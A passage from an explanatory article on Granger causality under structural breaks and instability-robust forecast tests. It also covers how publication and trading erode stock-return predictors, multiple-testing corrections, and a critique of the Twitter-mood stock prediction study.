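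The fourth example compares a rolling-window forecast that uses X with a forecast of zero. Call the window length R and the average coefficient within the window c. When X has a variance of 1, the two forecasts have equal expected errors if the next coefficient is

$$b = \frac{c}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{var}(e)}{2Rc}$$

With R = 100, c = 0.2 and a noise variance of 1, the formula gives a coefficient of 0.125. The forecast then gains exactly as much accuracy from X as it loses to the outdated coefficient and estimation error. The two forecasts would stay equally accurate only if the coefficient followed this formula at every date, so the example proves that the case is possible, but not that it is likely.

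Rossi concludes that forecasters should track how well their forecasts perform instead of testing the coefficients for breaks. This is sound advice for deciding whether to keep a signal. A break test is still useful for explaining why a signal failed, because a forecaster would respond differently to a changed coefficient than to a period when X varied little.

### Shifts that look like a relation

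A regime change can also produce a Granger finding between two series that are unrelated within each regime. Suppose X and Y are independent noise with a variance of 1, except that the average of each rises by 1 halfway through the sample. A high value of X suggests that the shift has already happened, which makes a high value of Y more likely. In a regression of Y on a constant, its own previous value and the previous value of X, the coefficient on X is 1/6. With 200 observations, the Granger test rejects the null of no Granger causality about two-thirds of the time. Within either half, the true coefficient on X is zero, so a forecaster who estimates Y's new average from recent data gains nothing from X.

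Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés (2008), in *Granger-Causality in the presence of structural breaks*, prove that for independent series with a break in level or trend, the F-statistic grows with the sample size, so with enough data the test always finds a Granger relation that doesn't exist. They also show that the usual precaution can fail. Researchers often use a Dickey-Fuller test to check whether a series wanders without returning to a fixed level or trend, and if it seems to, they analyse its changes instead of its levels. But a series with a broken trend can be misclassified as wandering, and taking its changes only turns the break in trend into a shift in average.

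In simulations with 50 observations, the Granger test found a relation between two independent series with broken trends 99% of the time. Virtually all of 10,000 simulated series also appeared to Granger-cause actual US national output from 1909 to 1988.

These rates exaggerate the danger from breaks alone. The regressions had one lag and neither a constant nor a trend, so two series that both rise over time would often have looked related even without a break. The paper also reports very high rates for series measured as changes, but under its stated settings the shifts in average are only about a hundredth of the size of the noise, which seems far too small to produce that result. The theorem is more reliable than the simulated frequencies.

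Breaks in volatility cause a similar problem for tests of whether one series' past volatility helps predict another's. Van Dijk, Osborn and Sensier (2004), in *Testing for causality in variance in the presence of breaks*, found that such tests reject the hypothesis of no causality far too often when the researcher ignores the breaks. Checking each series for volatility breaks beforehand largely solved the problem.

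### Testing for a break and a relation together

Stock and Watson looked for breaks with the sup-Wald test, also called the Quandt likelihood ratio (QLR) test. For each candidate date, the test takes the squared difference between the coefficients estimated before and after that date and divides it by the sampling variance of the difference. It then uses the largest of these statistics. For one coefficient, the 5% critical value for the largest statistic is between 8 and 9, compared with 3.8 for a single date chosen in advance.

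In the example where the coefficient goes from 0.3 to −0.3, the statistic is about 90 at the true break date. The test would reject easily, and the statistic would be largest close to that date. If the coefficient on X differs before and after a date, X must have helped predict Y in at least one of the two periods, but possibly only in the earlier one. A researcher who tests all the coefficients together may also reject because of a shift in Y's average that is unrelated to X. Forecasters hope for a signal with a constant coefficient, and such a signal will not make the test reject.

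Barbara Rossi proposed a Granger test in 2005 that covers both possibilities. Its null hypothesis is that the coefficient on X is zero at every date. When X and the noise have a variance of 1, the statistic for a possible break at date τ in a sample of T observations is approximately

$$W(\tau) = T\,\bar b^{\,2} + \frac{\tau(T-\tau)}{T}\,(\hat b_1 - \hat b_2)^2$$

where $\hat b_1$ and $\hat b_2$ are the estimates before and after τ, and $\bar b$ is their average weighted by the number of observations. The first term detects a constant relation and the second a changing one. For the sign reversal, they are 0 and 90. For a constant coefficient of 0.1, they are 10 and 0.

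Four statistics combine the evidence across dates. QLR\* takes the largest W. MeanW\* averages the W values and is best at detecting small departures from the null. ExpW\* averages their exponentials and is better at detecting large departures. Nyblom\* is designed for coefficients that drift randomly.

Rossi and Wang applied all four to a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. The table gives the p-values for three relations in their quarterly US data.

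| Relation | Ordinary test | ExpW\* | MeanW\* | Nyblom\* | QLR\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment → inflation | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Interest rate → inflation | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Inflation → unemployment | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Allowing for instability strengthened the evidence for the interest rate. It weakened the evidence for unemployment, because a test designed to detect many kinds of departure is less sensitive to a constant relation. The four versions give different results for the interest rate, so a researcher who ran them all and reported only the smallest p-value would overstate the evidence.

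For forecasts one year ahead, every version of the test rejected the null for every pair of variables, with p-values of 0.00, so the test doesn't help a forecaster choose between candidate predictors.

A rejection by the robust test means that X helped predict Y at some time in the sample. This is weaker evidence about the future than a rejection by the ordinary test, because a relation that reversed or disappeared decades ago is enough to make the robust test reject. A plot of W(τ) shows roughly when the relation changed. For unemployment and inflation, W(τ) rose above the 10% critical value around 1970 and 1980.

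### Following forecast accuracy over time

The fluctuation test works with out-of-sample forecasts rather than coefficients. Giacomini and Rossi (2010) introduced it in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Make forecasts with and without X for each date, using only earlier data.
2. For each date, calculate the benchmark's squared error minus the signal's, written $d_j$.
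3. Add up these differences over a moving window of m dates and scale the total:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j \in \text{window}} d_j$$

4. Plot $F_t$ and compare its highest point with a critical value that allows for the many windows.

The scaling factor $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences, adjusted for correlation over time. $F_t$ is essentially a Diebold-Mariano statistic for each window, but the critical value is around 3 instead of 1.6 to 2.

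Rossi illustrates the fluctuation test with the pound-dollar exchange rate. One theory holds that the gap between two countries' interest rates predicts changes in their exchange rate. Over the whole period since 1973, forecasts based on the theory had an MSFE of 0.0249, against 0.0245 for a forecast of no change, and ordinary tests found no significant difference. The fluctuation test showed that the interest rate forecasts were better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

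She found similar short episodes for the US equity premium. The default spread forecast the premium better than the historical mean did only sporadically, mostly in the 1950s and 1960s, and the term spread never did.

Giacomini and Rossi also proposed a test for one large reversal. It averages the $d_j$ separately before and after each possible reversal date, tests whether both averages are zero, and takes the largest test statistic across dates.

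All these methods need a lot of data. Suppose the coefficient is a constant 0.3, so that X explains about 8% of the variance of Y, far more than any credible signal explains for monthly stock returns. If the coefficients are estimated on the latest 100 observations and the window covers 200 forecasts, $F_t$ would average only about 1.8. The test would often miss this signal, so a plot of $F_t$ that never reaches significance is poor evidence that a signal never worked.

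Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, found that the fluctuation test has low power once it properly allows for correlation between successive differences $d_j$. They recommend applying sup-Wald tests directly to the differences instead.

If $F_t$ crosses the critical value, the signal improved forecasts during some past period, even after accounting for estimation error. That is closer to what a forecaster needs than a Granger test, but the period may have ended long ago. *Forecast evaluation tests* separates evaluating forecasts from selecting them because past performance may not indicate future performance when relative accuracy keeps changing. The latest value of $F_t$ is more relevant than the highest, but it is based on an average over a window that may itself contain a break.

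### Moving-window Granger tests

Shuping Shi, Peter Phillips and Stan Hurn developed Granger tests that date the start and end of a relation. At each date, the researcher computes the Granger statistic using only data up to that date. The estimated start is when the statistic rises above its critical value, and the estimated end is when it falls below again. The researcher uses a bootstrap to set critical values that account for running the test many times.

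The result depends on where the windows begin. The researcher can use an expanding or a rolling window, as in forecasting, or a recursive evolving window, which tries every starting date that allows a minimum window length and keeps the largest statistic.

These tests suit a forecaster better than a full-sample test because they can run in real time, but they detect changes with a delay. In the sign-reversal example with a rolling window of 100, the t-statistic would stay above 1.96 for about 17 observations after the break, on average, while the estimated coefficient had the wrong sign. The test would then detect no relation until about 83 observations after the break. The procedure's higher critical values would lengthen this gap.

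Tests on longer windows take longer to detect that a relation has ended. If a coefficient were 0.3 for 500 observations and zero for the next 500, a test on all 1,000 would still have an expected t-statistic of about 4.7. The recursive evolving window method also tests the full sample, so it would keep rejecting too. A rejection today therefore shows that X was informative somewhere in the chosen window, which is evidence about the present only if that window is short.

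### Relations in the tails

The tests so far check whether X helps predict the average of Y. A signal might instead predict only unusually bad or good outcomes. Quantile tests can detect this by modelling, for example, the level that Y falls below 5% of the time.

*Quantile Granger Causality in the Presence of Instability* (Mayer, Wied and Troster, 2024) extends Rossi's approach to quantiles. It combines a statistic that detects changes in the effect of X with one that detects a constant effect, and the resulting tests can cover one quantile or a range. In simulations where the coefficient reversed sign at the midpoint, the new tests had power, while the standard quantile test had none even in large samples. The new tests were also more powerful when the relation was constant, which Mayer, Wied and Troster found somewhat surprising.

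If the test rejects, a second procedure splits the sample at the most likely break and tests each part again. When the relation existed only in the last third of 500 observations, the better version of this procedure found the right number of breaks about 96% of the time. When the relation existed only in the middle third, the rate fell to 44%, and it reached 94% only with 1,000 observations. The coefficient in these simulations was 0.5, so X explained a fifth of the variance that the other predictor left unexplained. Short episodes of a weaker signal would be much harder to date.

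### Money and income

Economists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether the money supply Granger-causes national income, and Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés review some of the contradictory findings. Christiano and Ljungqvist found in 1988 that money predicted US output when both series were in log levels, but not when they were in growth rates. They attributed the second result to the test's low power when applied to growth rates. Hayo reported in 1999 that the relation appeared in both levels and growth rates. Stock and Watson acknowledged in 1987 that even slightly different specifications could give conflicting results.

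Both money and income grow over time and have had breaks in their growth, so a test on levels can produce the false findings described above. A test on growth rates is less likely to produce them but has less power.

Two researchers could also reach opposite conclusions from correct tests on honest data because they chose different periods. Suppose money helped predict income for only 40 quarters, with a coefficient of 0.5 in the standard example. A test on 80 quarters that include those 40 would have an expected t-statistic of about 2.2. With 160 quarters that include them, it would be about 1.6, which is no longer significant.

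*Granger causality tests in the presence of structural changes* shows that breaks can make the ordinary test misleading. It tests Canadian output and money with a version that first identifies the breaks. Shi, Hurn and Phillips applied moving windows to US data and found that money predicted income in some periods, including the early 1980s, but the periods they identified depended on the type of window. A 2012 study by Lee and Yang, cited by Mayer and colleagues, found only fragile evidence that money predicts average income, but strong evidence at the extremes of income's distribution.

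The most defensible reading is that money has helped predict income in some periods. That may be enough for a historian, but a forecaster still has no rule for recognizing when the next such period has begun.

### Exchange rates and commodity prices

Chen, Rogoff and Rossi reported in 2010 that the exchange rates of commodity-exporting countries predict commodity prices. This is plausible because a currency's value depends partly on what investors expect the country to earn from its exports, so it could move before export prices do. Mayer and colleagues cite the study as a case where Granger causality appears in tests that allow for structural breaks.

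Later critics traced the result to the price data, which were period averages rather than end-of-period prices. To see how averaging could produce it, suppose the commodity price follows a random walk, so nobody can forecast its changes. The exchange rate reacts to the same news at the same time, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher compares the average price in one quarter with the average in the next, but records the exchange rate at the end of each quarter.

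News that arrives late in a quarter barely affects that quarter's average price but fully affects the next quarter's, while the end-of-quarter exchange rate already reflects the news. The change in the exchange rate during one quarter therefore helps predict the change in the average price in the next, even in a model that includes the previous change in the average. With a correlation of 0.5, adding the exchange rate to a benchmark with one lag of the average price gives a relative MSFE of 0.94.

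The improvement in forecasts of the average is real and would appear out of sample as well as in sample. Allowing for instability would not remove it, because the averaging works the same way in every quarter. But it is useless to a trader, since the market price has already moved by the end of the quarter. Repeating the test with end-of-quarter prices would show whether exchange rates also contain information that the market does not yet have.

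### Links that strengthen in turbulent markets

Recent work on financial markets often defines regimes by market conditions instead of dates. Jing and Rocha (2026), in *When market boundaries weaken*, studied 127 cryptocurrencies, 127 ordinary currencies and 127 large US stocks from October 2017 to February 2024. They built a turbulence index that accounts for the usual correlations between returns and rises when returns depart from their recent pattern. They classed a day as turbulent if the previous day's index exceeded a threshold.

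They then estimated how much of the uncertainty in forecasting each variable, such as turbulence in one market, came from shocks to the others. The next table shows, in percentage points, the share each market's turbulence passed on to the rest of the system minus the share it received.

| Source of turbulence | Calm regime | Turbulent regime |
|---|---|---|
| US stocks | 6.5 | −11.7 |
| Ordinary currencies | −3.8 | 43.6 |
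| Cryptocurrencies | −0.5 | 4.0 |

In calm markets, stocks were a net source of shocks and currencies a mild net receiver. In turbulent markets, the roles reversed. An estimate from the full sample averages the two regimes, so it doesn't describe either one well. The full-sample estimate was that about 11% of forecast uncertainty came from other variables. Estimates from rolling one-year windows averaged 24% and peaked at 48% on 12 March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 crisis.

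Some of that difference is probably estimation noise. Even the lowest rolling estimate, 17%, is above the full-sample figure, which would be odd if the windows differed only in how calm they were. Short windows give less precise estimates of the coefficients that link variables, and errors in either direction add to the measured spillovers.

The results also don't show that anyone could have forecast better, because Jing and Rocha measured shares of forecast uncertainty within fitted models and made no out-of-sample forecasts. They chose the turbulence threshold using the whole sample, so a forecaster in 2018 would not have known it. They also filled in weekend prices for stocks and currencies by drawing a straight line from Friday to Monday, which puts part of Monday's news into Saturday's price. A forecaster would not have had that news on Saturday, and including it could create false links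 to cryptocurrencies, which trade all weekend.

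## How publication and trading weaken a signal

Forecasters themselves cause some regime changes. If a signal predicts a price, people can profit by trading on it, and their trades move the price.

### How trading removes a lag

Suppose good news in New York raises share prices in a second market, but part of the rise comes a day late. A trader who sees the news can buy in the second market at once and sell after the delayed rise. As more traders do this, their buying moves more of the rise to the first day, and yesterday's New York return becomes less useful for forecasting today's return in the second market. The news still affects that market as much as before, but the Granger causality weakens because it depended on the delay.

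Traders stop when the remaining predictable move no longer covers the cost of buying and selling. In the earlier example, the coefficient is 0.1. If X and the noise are daily returns with a standard deviation of 1%, the signal predicts a move of about 0.1% on a typical day. If buying and later selling costs 0.05%, traders act on any larger predicted move until the remaining move is 0.05%, and they ignore smaller ones. The table shows what a regression would then find at several costs, if X follows a normal distribution.

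| Cost of buying and selling | Coefficient left | Share of variance explained | Estimation window needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trades on the signal | 0.100 | 0.99% | 100 days |
| 0.20% | 0.095 | 0.90% | 110 days |
| 0.10% | 0.068 | 0.46% | 215 days |
| 0.05% | 0.038 | 0.15% | 680 days |
| 0.02% | 0.016 | 0.03% | 4,000 days |

With trading costs of 0.05%, someone who kept the old coefficient of 0.1 would make worse forecasts than someone who ignored the signal, because the old coefficient is more than twice the new one. A researcher with enough data could still detect the small relation that remains, and it could last indefinitely because nobody would profit from trading on it. The example ignores risk, which would make traders stop earlier and leave more of the signal.

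Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argued that stable patterns in returns are unlikely to last because they "will self-destruct when discovered by a large number of investors". Timmermann (2008), in *Elusive return predictability*, tested several forecasting models on US stock returns and found that they performed poorly most of the time but had short periods of modest success. He attributed this to investors' search for successful models, which keeps changing how returns behave.

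Running several models on noisy returns would also produce short periods of success by chance. The evidence that publication or trading weakened a signal is stronger when the decline follows the date other people learned of it. Rossi cites a 1999 study by Sullivan, Timmermann and White in which some trading rules stopped working shortly after their publication.

### Ninety-seven predictors before and after publication

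McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, compared returns before and after publication for 97 variables from 80 studies. For each variable, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold the fifth with the lowest. These variables predict which US stocks will earn more than others, whereas the signals discussed so far forecast a single series over time. Publication and trading should weaken both kinds of signal in a similar way, since in both cases traders can act on public information that predicts returns.

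| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Change from the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | −26% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.264% | −58% |

The changes in the last column come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its earlier returns, so they differ slightly from the changes in the averages.

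Returns could have fallen for two reasons. Researchers tend to publish variables that did well in their sample, partly by luck, and luck does not carry over to new data. Traders may also have learned about the predictor from the study and traded on it. Most traders have not read a study before it is published, so McLean and Pontiff use the 26% decline between the end of the sample and publication to estimate the effect of luck, which they call statistical bias. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to this trading.

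Luck accounted for 0.15 percentage points of the original 0.58% monthly return, leaving 0.43%. Traders then removed another 0.19 points, or about 43% of what remained.

### What this separation assumes

The calculation assumes that nobody traded on the predictors before publication, but drafts often circulate for years, and trading volume in the affected stocks had already risen by then. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of bias and 32% as a lower limit on the effect of publication.

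The timing of the decline also suggests early trading. Returns were about as high in the 12 months after the original sample ended as during the sample, and then fell by more than 0.20 percentage points for the rest of the period before publication. If luck were the only cause, they should have dropped as soon as the sample ended. McLean and Pontiff warn that dividing the data so finely makes the estimates less reliable.

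Another assumption is that nothing else reduced returns between the two periods. But trading costs fell and hedge funds grew over these decades, and publication always comes after the sample ends. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared published and unpublished predictors in the same month. The decline after publication was still 53%, so a trend common to all the predictors cannot explain most of it.

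The split between luck and trading is also imprecise. The decline before publication has a standard error of 0.077 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from about zero to 52% of the original return. The evidence that the declines before and after publication differ is stronger (p = 0.024).

Changes in trading support the idea that people acted on the research. After publication, the number of shares traded in the affected stocks was 18.7% higher than during the original sample. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them hoping to buy them back at a lower price, also concentrated more on the stocks with low predicted returns. The percentage of shares sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher for these stocks than for stocks with high predicted returns in the original samples, and about 0.46 points higher after publication.

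Portfolios based on published predictors also began to move together, as they would if the same traders held them, and almost stopped moving with portfolios based on unpublished predictors. Luck would not cause any of these changes. Predictors that relied on expensive-to-trade stocks also kept higher returns, as the cost example implies.

If traders race to act on a public signal, the returns should arrive sooner. LeCompte's *Post-discovery Effects on Anomaly Return Sequence* summarises a 2021 paper by Guy Kaplanski on 71 US predictors between 1973 and 2018. For the stocks they favoured, the annualised return on the first trading day of the month rose from 13.4% before discovery to 36.3% after publication, before trading costs. A trader who acted a day late would therefore have missed more of the return than before discovery.

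### Other stock markets

*Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) repeated the comparison with 241 predictors in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. The table gives average monthly returns for portfolios that hold equal amounts of each stock. The ranges for other countries cover several groups of markets and two ways of combining them.

| Period | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
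| Original study's sample | 0.74% | 0.37–0.48% |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.47% | 0.44–0.60% |
| After publication | 0.29% | 0.42–0.56% |

In a regression like McLean and Pontiff's, US returns fell by 38% after the sample period and by 62% after publication. None of the other 38 markets had a reliable decline after publication.

Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading protect the signals abroad. They first tested whether the decline was larger in the US because it had more large companies, whose shares are easier to trade, or predictors with higher original returns, which would attract more traders. Among companies larger than the New York Stock Exchange median, the decline was 66% in the US, and there was still no clear decline in seven other large markets. When they also matched the predictors on their original returns, the decline was 76–82% in the US and 25–38%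 in the other markets. Company size and original returns therefore explain part of the difference.

Restrictions on short selling may explain some of the rest, since traders who cannot short stocks with low predicted returns can use only half of the signal. The change after publication was about 0.15 percentage points a month more negative in countries where short selling was feasible. Jacobs and Müller also mention currency and political risk, weaker investor protection, limits on what funds may hold, and company accounts that are harder to obtain and compare. They did not identify which mattered most.

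Jacobs and Müller also disagree with McLean and Pontiff about the role of luck in the US decline. After the original US samples ended, the predictors' returns in foreign markets did not fall, and they were about two-thirds as large as the original US returns. They conclude that trading caused most of the US decline, including the part before publication.

The fact that foreign returns did not decline is weak evidence for this conclusion. Researchers had found most of the predictors in US data, so selecting lucky results had inflated foreign returns very little, and there was little inflation to disappear later. After the original samples ended, returns in the US and abroad were about the same. This would be expected if selection had inflated only the original US returns and trading then reduced returns further only in the US. Jacobs and Müller acknowledge that they cannot tell whether data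 mining explains the higher original returns in the US.

Data from before the original sample provide another check, because nobody could yet have traded on the study's findings. Jacobs and Müller cite a 2018 study by Linnainmaa and Roberts of 36 US predictors based on company accounts. After an adjustment for market risk, returns were about 60% lower both before and after the original sample period than during it. For these predictors, luck could explain the whole decline.

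### Whether most published predictors still work

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about published research. They built portfolios for 153 predictors, using data from 93 countries, and counted how many of the originally significant predictors still had a significant return. Hou, Xue and Zhang had earlier put the success rate at 35%. The table shows how the rate changed with each choice of method.

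| Method | Share of predictors that were significant |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's study | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more predictors and different portfolios | 55.6% |
| Leaving out predictors that were not significant in the original study | 61.3% |
| Adjusting returns for market risk | 82.4% |
| Standard correction for testing many predictors | 75.6% |
| Bayesian correction for testing many predictors | 82.4% |
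| Bayesian correction with data from all countries | 82.4% |

The adjustment for market risk made the largest difference. It subtracts the return a portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the whole market, and the remainder is called alpha. Stocks that move less than the market can have a low return but a positive alpha.

The Bayesian method starts by assuming that alphas are zero on average, then updates that assumption using all the predictors and countries together. If several similar predictors work, the evidence for each is stronger. The result for all countries weights each country by the size of its stock market. Outside the US, the estimated alphas were similar in size, but ordinary tests succeeded less often, mainly because the data covered fewer years.

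These results are compatible with a decline after publication, because Jensen and colleagues tested whether alpha was positive over the full period, including the years in which the original researchers found the predictor. A predictor can therefore lose half its alpha and still pass their test. McLean and Pontiff measured how much returns fell after those years, and they also rejected the hypothesis that returns had disappeared. In Jensen and colleagues' US data, average alpha fell from 0.49% a month in the original samples to 0.26% in later years, a decline of 47%.

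Their model expects some decline even without trading or selective publication, because the estimate in any sample includes some luck. If the true alphas have a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate comes from T months of returns with a monthly standard deviation of σ, the best forecast of the true alpha is the estimate multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2/(\tau^2 T)}$$

For their typical predictor, this is about 0.9. However, a predictor with one percentage point more alpha in the original sample had only 0.26 points more in the years after it, and 0.57 points more in the years before it. Trading on published research cannot explain the shortfall in the earlier years, but it could explain why the shortfall was larger in the later ones. Jensen and colleagues say that either data mining or trading could have reduced the strongest alphas. Kelly and Pedersen disclose that they also work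 for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm.

Investors may have trouble benefiting from the alpha that remains after publication. A positive alpha means that some combination of the market and the predictor's portfolio is better than the market alone, but investors have to estimate how much to put in each. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025) found in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication* that alphas after publication were positive and significant on average, but close to zero when the researchers estimated those amounts from data before publication. Estimation error can therefore discourage traders from removing what is left of a signal, much as trading costs do.

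### When a central bank acts on the signal

The Phillips curve is the idea that inflation rises with the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. Some economists have argued that the curve has weakened or disappeared because inflation appears unrelated to the gap. McLeay and Tenreyro (2020), in *Optimal inflation and the identification of the Phillips curve*, show that a central bank that does its job well can make the two appear unrelated even if the curve always holds.

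In a simple version of the argument, inflation, measured from the bank's target, depends on the output gap and on a cost shock u, such as a rise in oil prices:

$$\text{inflation}_t = k\,\text{gap}_t + u_t$$

The central bank uses interest rates to choose the gap that minimises $\text{inflation}^2 + w\,\text{gap}^2$, where w is the importance it gives to output. The best choice satisfies

$$\text{inflation}_t = -\frac{w}{k}\,\text{gap}_t$$

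Suppose k is 0.5 and w is 0.25. After a cost shock of one percentage point, the bank lets output fall one point below its sustainable level, and inflation rises by half a point. In the data, inflation rises by half a point for each point the gap falls, although a falling gap actually lowers inflation.

The gap then adds no predictive power to a benchmark based on past inflation either, because each quarter's gap equals −2 times that quarter's inflation. Real central banks have less control over the economy, so some predictive power may remain.

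McLeay and Tenreyro discuss ways around the problem and report evidence of a robust Phillips curve in US data. Leaving the output gap out of an inflation model may do no harm while policy stays the same. But if the central bank decided that the gap did not matter and stopped responding to it, the relation between the gap and inflation would return.

### Telling trading from an outside change

A Granger test cannot show whether a signal between two markets weakened because traders removed the delay or because the markets became less connected. The response within the same period can help distinguish the two. The table starts from Rapach and colleagues' estimates of how US shocks affect other countries' returns, and compares two invented changes that reduce the lagged coefficient equally.

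| Case | Total effect (λ) | Share in the same month (θ) | Same-month coefficient | Lagged coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.90 | 86% | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Traders remove most of the delay | 0.90 | 96% | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| The markets become less connected | 0.26 | 86% | 0.22 | 0.04 |

If traders caused the change, the same-month coefficient should rise slightly as the lagged one falls, whereas both should fall if the connection weakened. But faster news would have the same effect as more trading, and the same-month coefficient could change for other reasons at the same time.

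Comparing many signals gives stronger evidence than studying one, because with a single signal a researcher can't easily rule out that some other event coincided with publication. An outside change should affect published and unpublished signals at about the same date, while the effect of publication should follow each signal's own publication date. The effect of trading should be largest where trading is cheap, and the signal should recover if trading costs rise or traders lose their capital.

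GDP can't be traded, so trading is unlikely to explain why the US term spread became a weaker predictor of GDP growth after 1984. A change in monetary policy is more plausible, and a researcher could test this by checking whether the central bank began to respond differently to the economy at about the same time. For inflation, comparing regions within a country can also help test whether monetary policy has weakened a predictor. The central bank sets one interest rate for all regions, so it cannot offset a boom in one and a slump in another, and the effect of local demand on local prices should still be visible.

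## False findings from testing many signals and strategies

A Granger test at the 5% level finds a relation between two unrelated series about one time in twenty. A researcher can accept that risk for one pair chosen in advance, but many researchers look for signals by testing every pair in a large set. A set of 100 series has 9,900 directed pairs, because each series could lead any of the other 99. If all the series were unrelated, about 495 of those pairs would pass the test.

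Trying several lag lengths produces more false findings. Suppose the researcher runs each test with one, two, three, four and five lags and keeps the lowest p-value. In large samples, the chance of a false finding per pair is then about 12%, which makes more than 1,100 false relations. The chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the five tests were independent, but they overlap because a regression with five lags contains the regression with one.

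### Correcting for the number of pairs

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 9,900 pairs, the p-value must be below about 0.000005, which requires a t-statistic of about 4.6. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%, but the test misses most weak signals.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict procedure in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all the findings. The researcher chooses a rate q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and looks for the largest rank k at which

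$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

If k pairs have p-values below a cutoff c, chance alone would produce at most about mc of them, so the share of false findings is at most about mc/k. The procedure uses the highest cutoff that keeps this share at or below q and counts the k pairs with the smallest p-values as findings.

To compare the methods, suppose that 200 of the 9,900 pairs have a real relation with the coefficient of 0.1 from the earlier example, and that there are 1,000 observations and one lag. If the tests were independent, the average results would be:

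| Method | p-value needed | Real relations found, out of 200 | False relations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 177 | 485 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg with q = 10% | about 0.001 | 90 | 10 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000005 | 16 | almost always 0 |

Without a correction for multiple testing, almost three-quarters of the findings are false. But a strict threshold leads to overestimates of the real relations. A relation with a true coefficient of 0.1 passes the Bonferroni threshold only if its estimate is above about 0.14 by chance, and the estimates that pass average about 0.16. A forecaster who used 0.16 as the coefficient would get only about two-thirds of the available gain.

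Financial series usually move together, so the tests are correlated. The Bonferroni limit still holds, but it is stricter than necessary because many of the tests repeat one another. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. To guarantee it for every kind of correlation, the researcher has to divide q by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.8 for 9,900 tests.

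Correlation also makes the number of false findings less predictable. If all 9,900 relations were false and the tests were independent, the number passing at the 5% level would usually be between about 450 and 540. If the tests came in groups of 20 that always passed or failed together, the average would still be 495, but the usual range would be about 300 to 690. A researcher who found 650 relations that passed could not then conclude that 155 of them were real.

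Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization*, applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to tests of the 240 directed pairs among 16 US utility stocks, using hourly price changes. Eight of the pairs with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 involve the same company, Clearway Energy. Clearway may be linked to the other companies, but the eight tests are not independent evidence because they all use its price series.

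### Twitter mood and the Dow

Searching through many signals can produce a striking result, as in a well-known study of social media. Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010), in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, collected 9.9 million tweets from February to December 2008 and kept those that described the writer's mood with phrases such as "I feel". They turned these into seven daily series, one measuring how positive the tweets were and the others how calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy they were.

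They then tested whether each series Granger-caused daily changes in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, using one to seven lags. Four of the 49 tests had a p-value below 0.05, when two or three would be expected by chance. All four were for calmness, with two to five lags, and the lowest p-value was 0.013. These four tests share most of their data and lags, so they are not independent confirmations. None of the 49 results remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, or after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 10%. Even a lenient correction for the seven moods, but not for the choice of lag, raises the lowest p-value to 0.09.

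The study became famous for predicting whether the Dow would rise or fall with 86.7% accuracy. Bollen and colleagues trained a neural network on data up to 28 November 2008 and tested it on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. With past Dow values and calmness as inputs, it was right on 13 days. With past Dow values alone, it was right on 11, so calmness added two correct days. A model whose true accuracy was 11 out of 15 would get at least 13 right about 19% of the time, and the researchers compared seven models that used mood. Adding a second mood to calmness gave between 7 and 12 correct days.

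"Twitter mood predicts the stock market" reports a 3.4% probability that its 86.7% accuracy arose by chance, after allowing for the choice of test period. That calculation compares the network with a coin toss, not with the same network without mood data. The researchers also chose the three-week test period because the market had stabilised and nothing unusual had happened, which nobody could have known when it began on 1 December.

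In *Shy of the Character Limit*, Lachanski and Pav (2017) bought tweets that matched the original study's search terms and built their own measures of calmness. The original study left out tweets from before 28 February 2008 without giving a reason. When Lachanski and Pav started in July 2007 instead, none of their 20 Granger tests was significant at the 5% level, and the lowest p-value was 0.071. In the original period, one test in 20 was significant, as expected by chance. They found this even though they reported the lowest p-value from several ways of handling weekends, which favoured the mood hypothesis.

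They then forecast the 40 trading days from 4 November to 31 December 2008. The root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSFE, is in index points.

| Model and training data | Days with correct direction, without → with mood | RMSE, without → with mood |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from July 2007 | 24 → 25 | 273.5 → 272.7 |
| Nonlinear, from July 2007 | 27 → 23 | 331.1 → 295.7 |
| Linear, original period | 24 → 24 | 273.3 → 264.3 |
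| Nonlinear, original period | 20 → 22 | 440.5 → 335.5 |

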